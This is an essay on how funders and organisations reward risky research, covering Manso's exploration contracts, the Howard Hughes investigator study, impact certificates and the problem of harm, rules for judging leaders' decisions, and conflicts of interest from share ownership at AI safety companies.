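Gustavo Manso's 2011 theory of innovation is about people choosing between a familiar method and a new one. The new method will probably do worse at first, but people who try it learn whether it is better.

Suppose a research team's usual method succeeds in 50% of years. A new method has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it would succeed in 90% of years, and a 60% chance of never working. Its chance of success in its first year is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. The team keeps using the new method if it succeeds that year and otherwise goes back to the usual one.

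| | Chance of success in year 1 | Expected successes in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 50% | 1.50 |
| New method | 36% | 1.65 |

A funder who cares about all three years should want the team to explore. But if she renews the grant only if the team succeeds in the first year, the team has a better chance of keeping its money with the usual method. Manso showed that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for later success. It also protects people from early dismissal, or compensates them if they are dismissed. This also protects people who do no work, so the later reward has to be large enough to make working the better choice.

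In a contrasting model, described by the research blog Nintil, Vilkkumaa and others (2015) found that a funder looking for breakthroughs should start many projects and quickly end those that show no promise. Nintil objects that this assumes the projects are already there to be funded. Scientists propose what they think funders will support for long enough, so a funder known for quick cancellations will receive few ambitious proposals. A funder can use both models by stopping a project early when it has failed its own test, without holding that failure against the people who ran it.

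### The Howard Hughes investigators

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested the theory on American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, chooses scientists mainly for their ability and lets them change direction. It reviews their work leniently the first time and more strictly the second, which is close to Manso's contract. According to Nintil, the institute renews more than 80% of appointments, and scientists who lose their funding get two years to wind down. Most grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder, pay for a specific project, and the chance of renewal starts at about 30%.

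The economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had federal funding and had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They adjusted statistically for differences that existed between the groups before the appointments. By their preferred estimates, the institute's support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%.

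The investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. Their work used more novel keywords, and a wider range of journals cited it. This fits the idea that they were taking more risks, since greater fame alone would not obviously lead to more poorly cited papers.

Nintil thinks the effect may be too good to be true. Nobody assigned scientists to the two groups at random, and the institute picks people who have already had a major success. The figures below are the average for the institute's scientists divided by the average for the comparison group, without statistical adjustment.

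| | Before the appointment | End of career |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the most cited 5% | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Papers in the most cited 1% | 2.28 | 2.65 |

The institute's scientists were already far ahead, and their lead in the most cited papers grew by only 16%. Career totals may include work from before the appointment, which would hide part of the change, so the 16% isn't a reliable estimate of the effect. But it shows how much the 96% depends on the adjustments. These work only if the economists could measure everything that influenced the institute's choices. The institute interviews its candidates, and an interviewer may notice promise that doesn't appear in a list of publications.

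The comparison is also old, and it puts the typical federal grant at three years. Nintil found that fewer than 10% of such grants are that short. The institute also funded its scientists generously, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. Pierre Azoulay himself doubts that the model would work equally well on a larger scale. The institute supports about 250 people, and the next 2,500 would probably be less exceptional.

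For AI safety, the study is modest evidence for giving long, flexible grants to researchers with a strong record. It provides very little evidence about newcomers. It is also no guide to bets that can hurt outsiders, because a failed biology experiment usually wastes only the money and time put into it.

### Rewarding success without charging for harm

Someone who protects people from the cost of failure can make the opposite mistake. Consider a project with a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good and an 80% chance of doing 5 units of harm:

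True value: (0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 5) = −2

Value to someone paid only for benefits: (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 0) = +2

If the harm were 500 units instead of 5, the second sum would be the same. The founders of a risky company are in a similar position, since they can't lose more on their shares than the shares are worth.

This is a serious problem for retroactive funding, in which a funder pays for projects after they have succeeded. Retroactive funding is attractive because it is easier to see what worked than to predict it, and because a researcher without connections can earn money for a project that no committee would have approved. It could also correct some of the bias that Collman described, because it rewards people for good bets that others overlooked. Researchers need money before they succeed, so some supporters want them to issue impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit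 for a project. An investor buys the certificate early and hopes that a funder will later buy it to reward what the project achieved.

The price of a certificate can't fall below zero, because its owner can always throw it away. Investors would therefore pay up to 2 units for the project above, even though it makes the world worse by 2 units. The unilateralist's curse adds to the problem, because one overoptimistic investor is enough to fund a harmful project.

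One proposed fix is for the final buyer to pay no more than the project was worth *ex ante*. The project above would then earn nothing even if it succeeded, so investors would not fund it. But the buyer has to estimate the original odds after seeing the result, which exposes her to hindsight bias. She also has to do the forecasting that retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another option is to demand a deposit, which the project loses if it does harm. In the example, a deposit of 2.5 units would make investors indifferent to funding the project, because their expected loss of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 would equal their expected gain. A deposit of 5 would charge them for the full harm. This could work for a small project with clear and measurable risks. But it would exclude researchers without savings or backers, and no deposit could cover a catastrophe, which might also leave nobody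 alive to collect the money.

The buyer could also pay for a whole portfolio and subtract the harms from the benefits. Ten independent projects like the example would earn investors an expected 20 units if the buyer paid for each success separately. If she pays only when the total is positive, the expected payment falls to about 1.8, because at least four of the ten would have to succeed. But investors can avoid having the harms subtracted by putting each project in its own fund and abandoning the ones that do harm.

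Finally, buyers can refuse whole categories of work in which serious harm is likely, such as publishing methods that could help criminals. This is the simplest protection, and probably the best, but it works only if every buyer keeps to it. If investors expect even one wealthy and careless buyer to appear within ten years, they have a reason to fund a dangerous project now. People also disagree about whether much AI safety work is harmful, so a strict buyer would have to exclude a good deal of it.

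### Rules for organisations

Most AI safety organisations reward or penalise people for their bets by deciding whom to keep, whom to trust with later decisions and what to say about past ones. They don't trade certificates or adjust salaries by formula. The table compares five ways of making these choices.

| Rule | What it encourages | How people can game it | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing people for bad results | Effort, where results follow closely from it; elsewhere, safe projects | Choosing projects that can't visibly fail, or leaving before the results arrive | Many similar decisions with quick results |
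| Reviewing the process | Inquiry and good records | Deciding first and producing the paperwork afterwards | A few large decisions with a full file |
| Blameless reviews | Early and honest reports of mistakes | Calling negligence a fault in the system | Accidents that could happen again |
| Judging how leaders treated dissent | Seeking criticism and answering it | Thanking critics and ignoring them | Disputed decisions on which people spoke up at the time |
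| Tolerating waste but penalising foreseeable harm | Long shots with a mild worst case | Claiming that nobody could have foreseen the harm | Research funding, where most failures cost only money |

Participants in the 2024 discussion argued about most of these rules. A user called Ebenezer Dukakis opposed dismissal because people who have made a serious mistake have usually learned from it. He argued that if AI is a treacherous field and leaders lose their jobs after every mistake, inexperienced leaders will keep replacing one another. He added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had done a lot to create interest in artificial general intelligence, so a strict rule might also exclude some of Open Philanthropy's critics. His opponent answered that you can like and respect someone and still keep them away from a kind of decision they handle badly, as you might with a friend who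 can't control his drinking.

An organisation that dismisses its leaders must also decide who should replace them. Fowler had wanted objective third parties to reassess the leaders' past decisions, but when a reader suggested people who had "predicted this problem at the time", he agreed that they would be better. One participant said he had argued since 2018 that trying to influence AI companies from within would fail. The views of such people deserve more weight, particularly if their reasons have also turned out to be right. But someone who objects to every unusual grant will have predicted every failure, so the organisation should also ask which of its successes each candidate would have turned down.

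One user found Fowler's demand too close to scapegoating and quoted Google's advice to its engineers on blameless reviews. After a failure, reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They look for what made the mistake possible, because people who fear punishment hide problems. The practice began in health care and aviation. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

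Another user objected that this works inside an organisation, where someone in charge can order an investigation and act on what it finds. Nobody has that power over the leaders of the largest funder in a field, and many of their potential critics depend on their money. Dukakis agreed that this made a difference, and said he would have been more sympathetic to a demand for an investigation or an apology. An organisation can get most of the benefit of both approaches by separating them. The people who investigate what went wrong should have no say over anyone's job, and those who decide about jobs should act only on a pattern of results or clear evidence of negligence. A funder with nobody above it can ask outsiders to investigate and publish their report.

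An advantage of judging leaders by how they treated dissent is that the judgment doesn't depend on the result. The participant who proposed this would forgive a leader who turned out to be wrong if she had called the decision difficult and understood why others disagreed. He would not forgive one who had made critics look stupid or used her influence to keep people from hearing them. He thought everyone else shared responsibility for the mistake if nobody had objected strongly at the time.

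That last step is too generous in a small field. Another participant recalled being new to AI safety and keeping quiet because more respected people presumably had good reasons that they couldn't share. Grant applicants have even more reason to keep quiet. So leaders should get credit for seeking out criticism, but not for an absence of complaints.

Collman's distinction between waste and harm fits the theory best, as the row for serious harm in the pay example suggests. He wanted anyone who punishes clearly foreseeable harm to say explicitly that they won't punish wasted money. In his view, the best funding policies waste a lot of money in ways that nobody can justify grant by grant. Cases are harder to judge when the harm was possible but not obvious, such as the effect of Open Philanthropy's endorsement on OpenAI's recruiting. An organisation can make such cases easier to judge by writing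 down the worst possible outcome before it commits the money, because it can't later call that harm unforeseeable.

### Conflicts of interest

Rewards and penalties work badly when the person deciding also stands to gain from the decision in other ways. Money is the most visible example, but friendship can matter more, because it is easier to sell shares than to stop caring what friends think. Disclosing the connection isn't enough, so a funder should let a connected adviser answer questions about the grantee but leave the recommendation to someone else. In AI safety, whoever makes the recommendation will often know less about the subject than the adviser, which is worth accepting when the grant is large.

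Non-disparagement agreements can also limit what a former employee tells a funder about a company. The funder should first ask whether the former employee has signed one, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning.

Pledging shares to charity can even increase the conflict of interest that comes from owning them. Suppose one of Anthropic's early employees has $4 million in shares and has pledged half of them to charity. According to a colleague, the company adds three dollars for each dollar that early employees give, on up to half of their shares. At the current share price, her charities would receive $8 million. If the match rises and falls with the share price, a safety delay that lowered the price by 10% would cost her $200,000 and her charities $800,000.

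Carlsmith, who decided to keep his shares for the time being, considered rules under which a company would pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash, at the same total value. Without such a rule, safety staff could take large pay cuts by refusing their shares, but safety work would then attract fewer of the strong researchers who also care about money. He also pointed out that a company's leaders have more shares than its safety staff and more influence over its decisions.

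Of these, paying anyone who assesses a model's safety in cash of equal value instead of shares seems the best first step, because it removes a large bias without making the job less attractive. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's move saw an advantage in shares, since an employee who owns some can tell her colleagues that caution will cost her money too. That may help in an internal argument, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether she is being brave or has been swayed. Equal cash doesn't remove every pressure, because an assessor who annoys her managers can still lose her salary. A company could guarantee its safety assessors two years' pay if it dismisses them after an unwelcome finding, much as the Howard Hughes institute gives its scientists time to wind down.

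None of this applies to the company's leaders, who can overrule an assessor and whose wealth depends on the company's growth. Paying them in cash would be a much larger change, and investors usually want them paid in stock. Unless leaders' pay changes, someone without a financial stake in the company has to be able to stop a release.
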